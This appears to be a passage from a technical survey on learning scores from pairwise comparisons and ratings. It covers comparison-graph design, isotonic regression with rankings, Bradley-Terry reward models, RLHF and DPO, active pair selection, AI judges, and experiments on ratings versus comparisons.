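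In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) use an electrical circuit to describe how the error in estimated scores depends on which pairs people compare. Each item is a junction, and each compared pair is a one-ohm resistor. Resistances in a row add up, as errors do along a chain of comparisons. Parallel routes lower the resistance, just as several independent routes between two items improve the estimate of the gap between their scores. For the Bradley-Terry model with many comparisons of each pair, they prove that the squared error is roughly proportional to the resistance divided by the number of comparisons per pair.

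The table applies this rule to 100 items, with every comparison equally noisy and each design's comparisons spread evenly over its pairs. The last column shows how many comparisons each design needs for the same average accuracy, as a multiple of the number the complete design needs.

| Design | Different pairs | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,950 | 1 |
| Star | 99 | 2 |
| Two complete groups of 50, joined by one pair | 2,451 | 14 |
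| Chain | 99 | 34 |

The chain's disadvantage grows with the number of items, d. Shah and colleagues proved that the total squared error grows in proportion to d² for the complete design and the star, but at least as fast as d³ for the chain. Their bounds for the chain left a gap between d³ and d⁴, and they conjectured a formula that would make the rate d³. Lee and Courtade confirmed one direction of the conjecture in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. Hendrickx and colleagues found the rate for the Bradley-Terry model, up to a constant factor, when people compare each pair many times, in *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model*. Shah and colleagues also tested five designs with crowdworkers on three tasks, and the complete design generally had the lowest error and the chain the highest.

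Shah and colleagues show that a learner can achieve the same rate as the complete design without comparing every pair. It can use *expander graphs*, in which each item is compared with only a fixed number of others but no group of items is poorly connected to the rest. Randomly chosen pairs usually work well too, if there are enough to connect all the items. The star has a practical weakness not shown in the table. If the reference item is much better or worse than the rest, nearly every result is predictable.

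These findings partly conflict with the advice to compare items with similar scores. Close pairs are individually the most informative, but a learner that compares only neighbours in the ranking produces a network much like a chain, which is a poor design. Adaptive pairing can also produce two weakly linked groups, another poor design. A sensible compromise is to compare mostly close pairs and include some pairs whose scores are further apart. In chatbot data, the answers to each prompt form a separate network of comparisons.

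Shah and colleagues prove that asking people to pick the best of several items, instead of the better of two, does not change how fast the error shrinks. For any fixed number of items per question, only the constant factors change.

### Predicting scores from features

All these results treat each item separately, so they cannot be used to score an item that nobody has judged. In the paper that contains the AirBnB study, Xu and colleagues instead estimate a function f that predicts a score from an item's features. They use the word "labels" for the direct answers, which are numerical ratings.

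Their method for functions of unknown shape combines a few ratings with a ranking of many items. For rental listings it would work like this:

1. Use comparisons to rank n listings from cheapest to most expensive.
2. Get price estimates for m of them, chosen at random.
3. Adjust these estimates as little as possible so that they never fall as one moves up the ranking. This is *isotonic regression*. If the estimates in ranked order are $80, $120, $100 and $150, the middle two are in the wrong order, and both become $110.
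4. Give every other listing the adjusted price of the nearest rated listing below it in the ranking.
5. To predict the price of a new listing, find its *nearest neighbour*, the ranked listing whose features are most similar, and use that listing's price.

Assume that small changes in the features cause only small changes in the score, and that the ranking is perfect. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected squared error with d features is

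m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/d)

With ratings alone, the error is m^(−2/(d+2)), where m is the number of ratings and d is the number of features. When there are more features, the error falls more slowly as ratings are added. Statisticians call this the *curse of dimensionality*, and it arises because, with many features, even the nearest rated item is likely to be quite different from the new one. With eight features, the error is m^(−1/5), so halving it takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many ratings. With an ample ranking, only the m^(−2/3) term matters, and halving the error takes 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as many ratings for any number of features.

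With a ranking, the curse of dimensionality applies to the number of ranked items instead of the number of ratings, because the second error term still depends on d. Halving that term takes 16 times as many ranked items with eight features, and 1,024 times as many with 20. The next table shows what the formulas require to reduce each error term to 0.1, again leaving out constants.

| Features | Ratings alone | Ratings with a ranking | Items in the ranking |
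|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 32 | 100 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 32 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 100 billion | 32 | 10 billion |

Sorting 10,000 items takes about 130,000 comparisons, which is more than the 100,000 ratings it replaces. At this level of accuracy, the method saves money with eight features only if a comparison costs less than about three-quarters as much as a rating. The method is more useful when the ranking already exists, or when ratings are scarce for a reason other than price, such as privacy. It also becomes more useful at higher accuracy, because the number of items to rank grows more slowly than the number of ratings needed without a ranking.

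Xu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on either term by more than logarithmic factors. The second term would remain even with exact scores for all n items, because new items fall in the spaces between them. The first term remains because the score may rise steadily with one feature, in which case the features already give the order and the ranking adds no information.

### When the ranking has mistakes

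If a share ν of all pairs is in the wrong order, the guarantee gains a third term, √ν, so a ranking with 1% of its pairs reversed could add an error of about 0.1. The added error may be smaller than this, since Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound of only ν² for it. To guard against a bad ranking, they suggest fitting the function with and without it and keeping whichever version better predicts a held-out set of ratings.

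Scattered mistakes do much less harm. If every comparison is correct with probability at least a fixed amount above one half, Braverman and Mossel's sorting method can correct most of the errors. With four or more features, the guarantee is then the same as for a perfect ranking, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The Bradley-Terry model does not satisfy this condition on the probabilities.

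In simulations with eight features, the method used a perfect ranking of 1,000 items and about 50 noisy ratings, and predicted nearly as well as ordinary nearest-neighbour methods given exact scores for all 1,000. With 100 ratings, a version that averaged five neighbours beat ratings alone until the noise behind the ranking was about twice the noise in the ratings. When comparisons had to be paid for one by one and were as noisy as the ratings, the method beat ratings alone if a rating cost at least twice as much as a comparison.

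The method also worked for predicting people's real ages from 128 features of their photographs. Using a ranking of 4,063 faces by how old they looked, it outperformed the alternatives when fewer than 500 real ages were available. By the formula, a ranking of that size should hardly help with so many features, since 4,063^(−2/128) is 0.88. But the formula describes the worst case, and real faces probably vary in far fewer than 128 independent ways. However, the ranking was unusually good, and it came from averaging about 38 people's age estimates per photograph, not from comparisons.

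### When the score is a weighted sum

The learner needs far fewer comparisons if the score is a weighted sum of the features. Each comparison then labels the difference between two items' features, so finding the relative sizes of the weights becomes a classification problem. Doubling all the weights would leave every comparison unchanged, so the learner uses ratings to find their overall size.

When the learner chooses its comparisons actively and they contain no mistakes, the squared error with m ratings and n comparisons is roughly

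1/m + e^(−n/d)

With ratings alone, the rate is d/m. For 50 features and a target of 0.01 for each term, the learner needs either 5,000 ratings alone or 100 ratings and about 230 comparisons, according to the formulas. If the comparisons are random, the second term becomes d/n, and the learner needs 100 ratings and 5,000 comparisons. Random comparisons therefore replace ratings about one for one, so they save money only if they are cheaper. Choosing which items to rate helps less than choosing which to compare, because it can improve the d/m rate only by a constant factor.

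Xu and colleagues ran simulations with 50 features and a budget that would buy 50 ratings. When the combined method chose pairs actively, it won only if a rating cost more than about three times as much as a comparison. When it chose pairs at random, a rating had to cost more than about five times as much. With ratings at five times the cost of comparisons, the random version helped only when the budget would have bought fewer than 250 ratings.

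These break-even prices probably understate the value of human comparisons. The simulated judge answered each comparison by drawing a noisy score for each item and choosing the higher one, which is no more accurate than subtracting two ratings. People often compare items more accurately than that, and in the AirBnB study the combined methods beat ratings alone when a comparison cost about as much as a rating.

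### Why some ratings remain necessary

Suppose a function predicts the price of every listing correctly. Doubling its predictions, squaring them or taking their logarithms would change the predicted prices but not their order. These changes are *monotone transformations*. Comparisons that reveal only the order cannot distinguish the correct function from the transformed ones, even if people compare every pair without error.

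This seems to conflict with the results of Shah and colleagues, who recover distances between scores from comparisons alone. They can do this because Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model assume an exact link between the gap in two items' scores and how often the better item wins. Xu and colleagues assume only that the better item wins more often than not, and they regard it as unnatural for a model to yield scores without any ratings.

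Those distances depend on the choice of curve. If one item beats its rival 76% of the time and another beats its rival 99% of the time, the second gap is 3.3 times the first on the normal curve and 4.0 times on the logistic curve. The order of the items is the same on either curve. A large dataset can show that a curve is wrong, because the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, but the two curves are hard to tell apart on ordinary amounts of data. The lack of information about how strong preferences are also matters in AI training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method using only ordinal feedback can always select the best available model.

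The number of ratings needed to learn what comparisons leave unknown depends on what else is known about the score. If the score is a weighted sum, comparisons leave only the overall size of the weights unknown, plus a constant if the sum includes one. Doubling the ratings then halves the remaining squared error. If the score could be any increasing function of the ranking, the whole function has to be estimated from ratings, and halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as many ratings.

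## How preference comparisons train AI systems

A reward model, like the price predictors of Xu and colleagues, predicts a score from an item's features. The item is a prompt with one possible answer, and a large neural network computes the features from the text. But developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons alone, without the ratings that Xu and colleagues needed to turn an order into prices.

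### From two answers to a trained model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure. Developers begin with a language model that they have already trained on examples of good answers. They then take four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt, x, and sample two answers.
2. Ask a person which answer is better.
3. After collecting many such choices, fit a reward model r(x, y), which gives a score to answer y for prompt x.
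4. Train the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they began with.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model. If y⁺ is the answer the person preferred and y⁻ is the other one, the loss for that comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic curve. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is therefore close to zero when the model gave that choice a high probability, and large when it gave it a low one. Training changes the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss.

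A toy reward model scores answers on only two features. The first is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the second is the answer's length in hundreds of words. The weights start at 0 and 0.5, so the model rewards length and ignores correctness. A person prefers a correct answer of 200 words to a wrong one of 300 words. The model scores these answers 1.0 and 1.5, so it gives the person's choice a probability of σ(−0.5), or 38%, and the loss is 0.97.

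The gradient step changes each weight in proportion to 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 times the difference between the two answers on that feature, which is +1 for correctness and −1 for length. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 0.31 and 0.19. The scores are now 0.69 and 0.57, the probability of the person's choice rises to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. The step also changes the scores of all other answers, to any prompt, because they depend on the same two weights. If the preferred answer had already been 3 points ahead, the factor would have been 0.05, and the comparison would have changed the weights very little.

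The fourth step uses reinforcement learning. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, and researchers call this rule a *policy*, written π. Training looks for the policy with the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting model's policy, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that has become 100 times as likely as at the start loses 4.6β points. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

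### Robots, summaries and instructions

Researchers applied this method to robots and games before applying it to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or define with a formula. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. They could also declare a tie or say that they couldn't compare the clips. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

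| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning on most games, as good as the true reward on some |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | about 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the game |

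The researchers answered the queries for the last three tasks themselves. They used comparisons mainly because they "found it much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". They based this on experience rather than measurement. Their test of comparisons against scores used a simulated judge, so it could not show how consistent people are.

Christiano and colleagues also changed the Bradley-Terry model slightly. The standard model predicts almost no mistakes when one clip is far better than the other, but people sometimes make them even on easy questions, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random. They also had to choose how long the clips should be. Raters needed some time to understand even the shortest clip, so showing them single frames used their time poorly. Longer clips were more useful per question but less useful per frame.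 The researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. The dataset contains 64,832 comparisons between two summaries of the same post. People preferred the summaries written by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original human ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from the models trained on comparisons writing longer summaries.

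OpenAI then used the method to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. In Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which took less time than comparing them in pairs. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. The full set of about 33,000 training prompts therefore yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

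The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers contain less information than 36 separate comparisons. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent yes-or-no choices could carry. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs and treated them as separate data, each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. The reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, meaning that it matched the training choices too closely and predicted new ones less well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the loss over them. This also reduced computation, because the network processed each answer only once.

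The labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time. There was limited room for improvement, because with 73% agreement between labelers, even a model that always picked the more popular answer would match an individual labeler only 73% to 84% of the time. It would match 84% of the time if labelers disagree equally often on every pair, and 73% if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

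### Why the missing zero point does little harm

A reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers written by labelers. These conventions are harmless because the policy that maximises the score minus the penalty has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

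The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its score. It then divides each product by Z(x), the sum of the products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β is 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Score | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0.60 | 28% |
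| B | 30% | 1 | 0.82 | 38% |
| C | 10% | 2 | 0.74 | 34% |

Adding 5 to all three scores multiplies each product and their sum by e⁵, or about 148, so the final probabilities stay the same. Since each prompt has its own Z(x), one can add 5 for one prompt and subtract 3 for another without changing the best policy for either. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in general. Comparisons can't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores, but this kind of training doesn't require it.

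Unlike a film classifier, a chatbot has to give some answer to every prompt, and it only matters which possible answer is best. A refusal is also an answer, and a judge can compare it with the others. But a developer still can't tell from the scores whether the best available answer is good enough to show anyone.

The unit of the scores does affect training. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, so the model moves further from its starting point. A developer can correct for this by changing β, but a single β can't correct for scores that are too spread out on some prompts and too close together on others.

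*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same cancellation to avoid a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the best policy for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In practice Z(x) is too expensive to calculate, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one score from the other. In the table, B rises from 30% to 38% and A falls from 60% to 28%. The logarithms of those two ratios are 0.23 and −0.77, and they differ by 1.0, which is exactly the gap between the two scores. The policy's own probabilities therefore contain all the score differences. Putting them into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

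−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)))

Developers can train the language model directly by minimising this loss. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, and the adjustment is largest when the model's implied scores rank the two in the wrong order. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO performed at least as well as training with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning.

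Some newer methods do need a zero point. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes one that encourages the language model to explore by giving a bonus to reward models under which the best policy would score highly. Without a fixed zero, adding a constant to every score could increase the bonus without limit, so the method requires the scores to average zero over a fixed distribution of answers.

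### How far the parallel with active learning goes

The reward model is the latent score from the earlier proofs, extended to answers that nobody has judged. The earlier argument that comparisons help when judges differ also applies here. About 40 contractors supplied the data for Ouyang and colleagues, and some were surely stricter than others, but strictness doesn't affect a ranking. The judges may still want different things, though, and Koriyama and Liang (2026) point out in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that one score per answer can't represent such differences.

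Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, in which a person writes the whole answer. This is a strong reason to collect comparisons rather than demonstrations, but it doesn't show whether comparisons are better than ratings. Koriyama and Liang describe comparisons as often easier to collect and more reliable than scores, and attribute the argument to the papers behind widely used training methods. The crowdsourcing studies partly support this claim. Direct comparisons contained fewer errors than ratings in most tasks, but each comparison took about as long as a rating.

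The mathematically proven savings carry over much less well to ordinary RLHF. The largest came from finding the boundary between two classes with fewer labels, but ordinary RLHF has neither such a boundary nor class labels. The proofs about estimating scores are a better match, but they guarantee only that the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers.

Judges compare only answers to the same prompt, so they can't sort all the answers as one large pool. With nine answers per prompt, a labeler sorts nine items and then starts again with nine new ones. The robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues were closer to the earlier theory in this respect. Their clips usually began in different situations, so the judge was placing different moments on a single scale. The comparisons left only one constant in the rewards undetermined, and the researchers set it by giving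 the predicted rewards an average of zero. Such a constant can matter in a game, because adding a positive constant to the reward at every moment favours longer games. That could not happen in these experiments, because all episodes had the same length. The researchers had removed early endings to avoid giving away information about the task.

The early system also chose its questions adaptively, an approach that Stiennon and colleagues deliberately abandoned in their work on summaries. An earlier project had collected comparisons continuously during training, and its labelers rewarded summaries that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent labelers large batches of pairs and retrained their models between batches. They also trained the labelers, answered their questions and monitored their work. Labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly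 more often than the researchers agreed with each other. Ouyang and colleagues could also have alternated between collecting comparisons and training many times, but most of their comparisons used answers from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Adaptive collection can mean two things. In *online* training, judges compare answers from the latest version of the model, so the data reflect its current behaviour. In *active selection*, an algorithm picks the pairs it predicts will be most informative. A method can use either or both.

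There is clear evidence that collecting comparisons throughout training helps. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. They also tested active selection. They trained three reward models on different samples of the data and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. The results were mixed, and on some tasks random pairs worked better.

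"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggested that reducing the number of comparisons further would save little money. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Reducing the number could save more when the judge is a doctor or has to read several pages, because each comparison then costs more.

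Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, treat the choice of pairs as a classification problem. Each item is a pair of answers, labeled by which answer wins. This brings back a class boundary, but it is known to lie where the two answers' scores are equal, because swapping the answers reverses the sign of the gap between their scores.

Zhao and Jun's method maintains a confidence interval for the gap between the two options in each pair. Suppose the estimated gap is 3, give or take 2, for one pair and 0.2, give or take 0.5, for another. The first interval runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is clear. The second runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either option could still win. Several existing methods would select the first pair for the next query because its interval is wider. Zhao and Jun's method subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error, which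 gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, and selects the pair with the highest result.

The paper uses an extreme example to show how many questions this can save. In it, d pairs have no features in common, so an answer about one gives no information about the others. All the gaps are 1 except for one small gap, ε. A method that looks only at the width of the intervals spreads its questions almost evenly across the pairs and needs a number of questions proportional to d/ε². The new rule stops asking about the easy pairs early and needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 200 questions instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Real pairs share many features, so the saving would normally be smaller.

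A more elaborate version of the method has a general guarantee on how many questions it needs. The bound depends on the actual gaps in the data rather than the worst case. Its main term is within a constant factor of a lower limit that applies to every method, though the factor grows as preferences become more one-sided. To obtain the guarantee, the algorithm has to repeat all its main questions at the end, because the statistical theory requires answers that had no influence on which questions it asked.

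Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a final layer that turned its features into a score, adding 50 comparisons at a time. Over 50 runs, models trained on comparisons chosen by the rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than models trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other methods. Zhao and Jun measured accuracy at equal numbers of comparisons and did not estimate how many comparisons the rule would save. In a second test, each reward model picked the best of eight new answers to a prompt, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The simpler rule did better than all five alternatives, but some of the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

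These gains may not carry through to a finished chatbot. The method is designed to get the winner of every pair right, so it focuses mostly on near-ties, where choosing the wrong answer does the least harm. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the system trained on it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this more directly with a method that looks for the uncertain pairs that matter most for improving the policy. Its guaranteed bound grows only polynomially with the parameters of the problem, while earlier bounds grew exponentially with some of them.

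The largest reported reduction in comparisons comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the result of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They expect, by extrapolation, that the advantage will reach a thousandfold at a million comparisons. The tenfold reduction does not isolate the effect of actively selecting which answers to compare. The new algorithm makes that selection using the reward model's uncertainty, but it also updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts, while ordinary RLHF in this experiment took all its answers from the starting model.

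Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by also shifting the zero point, adding a small positive constant to every training signal. In theory, adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change which policy is best, but it can affect the path that training takes. Their algorithm trains partly on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, and the effects of the constant don't cancel out in a sample selected this way.

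*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of active selection by using online DPO in every run and changing only how pairs were chosen. It tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long. Its one clear benefit was stability. With the smallest Gemma model, some of the random runs collapsed and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge, while accuracy barely changed with active selection.

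This result counts against one selection rule, which is almost the opposite of the one Zhao and Jun propose. The method that Oh and colleagues tested first picks the prompts on which the model's answers vary most, then picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap in score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those are the comparisons with the most predictable results. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used other rules and reports that actively chosen pairs produced better reward models and better trained models than pairs picked by fixed rules. The benefit seems to depend on the selection rule and the baseline. Selecting pairs is also easier to justify when each judgment is expensive, and in all of these recent training experiments the judgments were cheap because no person made them.

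### Preferences from AI judges

Developers were already using AI-generated preferences a few years ago. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which people wrote a rubric for a quality such as harmlessness and a language model applied it to pairs of answers. In 2026 research, AI judges both stand in for people in experiments and supply training data. Asghari and colleagues simulated human choices with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Oh and colleagues collected preferences from several reward models and three versions of GPT-5. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also relies on AI judges and leaves an interface for human annotators to future work.

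Replacing human judges with an AI weakens some of the reasons for asking for comparisons. With a single AI judge, there are no differences between raters in how they use the scale. If the judge is a reward model, it scores each answer instead of comparing them. The simulator of Asghari and colleagues then draws a winner at random, with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to that pair of scores. Only in this case is the data processing inequality decisive, because the comparison is derived from two ratings, and a learner with access to those ratings would do at least as well. The simulation is still a reasonable way to test a method before using human judges. But its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which is also the model that the learner fits, and human choices are unlikely to match it so closely.

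When a language model reads two answers and picks one, its choice may not match the scores it would give them separately. Whether its comparisons are more accurate than its ratings is therefore an empirical question, as it is for people.

When judgements are easy to get, it is also easy to overtrain a model against a poor judge. When Oh and colleagues used a small, weak reward model as the judge, it often rated the trained models above their starting versions in more than 90% of comparisons, but some of those models had lost over 10 points of accuracy on general benchmarks. With a stronger reward model, the win rates were only 50% to 60%, and the accuracy losses were smaller.

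## Experiments that vary the form of feedback given to AI systems

To find out whether comparisons train an AI system better than absolute answers, researchers must keep the task and the items the same and change only the question. Few have done this, and in several of the experiments a computer program answered some or all of the questions. Experiments that use a program this way can show how well a training method uses each kind of answer, but not how well people answer each kind of question.

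### Scores and comparisons for robots and games

Christiano and colleagues compared comparison queries with absolute labels in their 2017 work on robots and Atari games. A program that knew the true reward acted as the judge. In the normal version, it picked whichever of two clips had the higher total reward. In the alternative version, it gave a clip's total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. The robot runs used 700 simulated answers each, and the Atari runs generally used 5,500.

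On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better than scores. On the Atari games, the two forms gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better.

The robot result is surprising because the program derived its comparisons from the scores without error, so the scores contained all the information in the comparisons and more. Christiano and colleagues think the scores were hard to fit. Rewards on the robot tasks vary greatly in size, and the largest dominate the squared error. If one clip earns 100 points and another earns 1, a 10% error on the first adds 100 to the total squared error, while a 100% error on the second adds only 1. The Atari games avoided this problem because the researchers had clipped the rewards, so the model had to predict little more than their sign. The robot result is evidence about one way of training on scores, and scaling them differently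 might have changed it. Because a program gave all the feedback, the result also doesn't show whether either form saves people time.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments, seven with robots and three with cars. They simulated ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of a flawed attempt, "descriptions" that give a value to a whole group of similar situations, and comparisons between two such groups. They trained each reward model on about 10,000 items of feedback. Other forms matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. The two forms that cover groups of situations usually did best, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task.

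To imitate human error, Metz and colleagues added noise to the underlying rewards and then derived the comparisons from the noisy rewards. A simulated comparison was therefore no more accurate than subtracting two noisy ratings. Shah and colleagues found that people usually compare more accurately than that, which is the main reason for asking them to compare. However, Metz and colleagues also favored comparisons by dropping pairs with nearly equal rewards, which are the hardest to compare. The success of descriptions is also hard to generalize to people, because the program computed the average reward of each group exactly and it is not obvious how a person would.

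Averaging the six reward models worked as well as the best single form of feedback in HalfCheetah, an environment with a running robot, but no better than the average single form in Walker2d. Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the agent trained on it performed. Some models that tracked the true reward closely produced poor agents, and some that tracked it badly produced nearly expert ones. This is a reason for caution about experiments that evaluate only the reward model, as some on language models do.

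### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked how often ratings and comparisons lead to different conclusions about the same pair of chatbot answers. They used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or "equal". The table combines three workers' judgements for each form of feedback and shows the percentage of pairs in each cell.

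| | Compared: equal | Compared: first better | Compared: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Rated: first better | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Rated: second better | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Ratings and comparisons agreed on 40.6% of the pairs, and the paper emphasizes the other 60% or so, where they disagreed. They picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. In the remaining 45%, one form produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, they picked the same one about two-thirds of the time. The overall agreement of 40.6% is still weak, since two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of ties and winners would have agreed on 33% of pairs.

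People who answer the same question also disagree. When Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63% of the time. Changing the question therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each side of the table pools three workers and should be steadier than one. Different people also gave the ratings and the comparisons, so the design cannot separate the effect of the question from the effect of the person. Nor did it equalise the time spent on each kind of feedback, as each pair needed two ratings but only one comparison.

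GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both absolute labels and comparisons for 42,000 pairs of responses. Its labels and comparisons agreed on 42% of the pairs and favored opposite responses on 8.9%. Some of the ties in the comparisons came from the procedure, because the researchers asked for each comparison in both orders and recorded "equal" if the choice changed. In a small test, GPT-4's labels and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs.

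Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for two answers shown together. These conflicted with the scores for answers shown alone on 58% of 500 pairs. Both sets of scores came from absolute queries, so the second answer on the screen may have caused the conflict, as the second dictionary did in Hsee's experiment. The workers' explanations show no simple pattern. In one example, workers who compared answers liked one for its dense detail, while workers who rated it marked it down for the same reason, which is the opposite of the tendency described in the paper's abstract.

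The disagreements were concentrated among answers of similar quality, where choosing either answer does less harm. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the 2026 study of expert aesthetic judgement, found a smaller difference between comparisons and ratings. Individual experts' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items and 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them. One expert gave the lowest or highest rating to 10% of the items, and another gave one of those ratings to 81%. The agreement figures are per judgement, not per hour of work.

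### Training on one form and testing on another

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers by Alpaca-7B. People judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model, either by choosing the better answer or by rating each separately. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

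| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better one | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Rating each one | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The paper concludes that each kind of test favours the model trained on the same kind of data, but the evidence is stronger for comparisons. The model trained on comparisons was well ahead when people chose between responses, while the 0.7-point lead of the model trained on ratings, when people rated responses, could be chance with 553 prompts. Ratings also produce more ties, and since a tie counts as half a win for each side, a test based on ratings would shrink a real difference. Anyone who reports that one form of feedback trains better models should at least say which form the test used.

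The ratings used for training cost $150 and the comparisons cost $600, partly because the AI answered every comparison twice. The researchers discarded ties, which a Bradley-Terry model fitted in this way cannot use. That left roughly 25,000 comparisons, about as many as there were ratings.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) reports a more closely matched comparison using human data. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers. They rated each answer on several five-point scales, including helpfulness, and then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people did each task. The final dataset had 6,766 training pairs.

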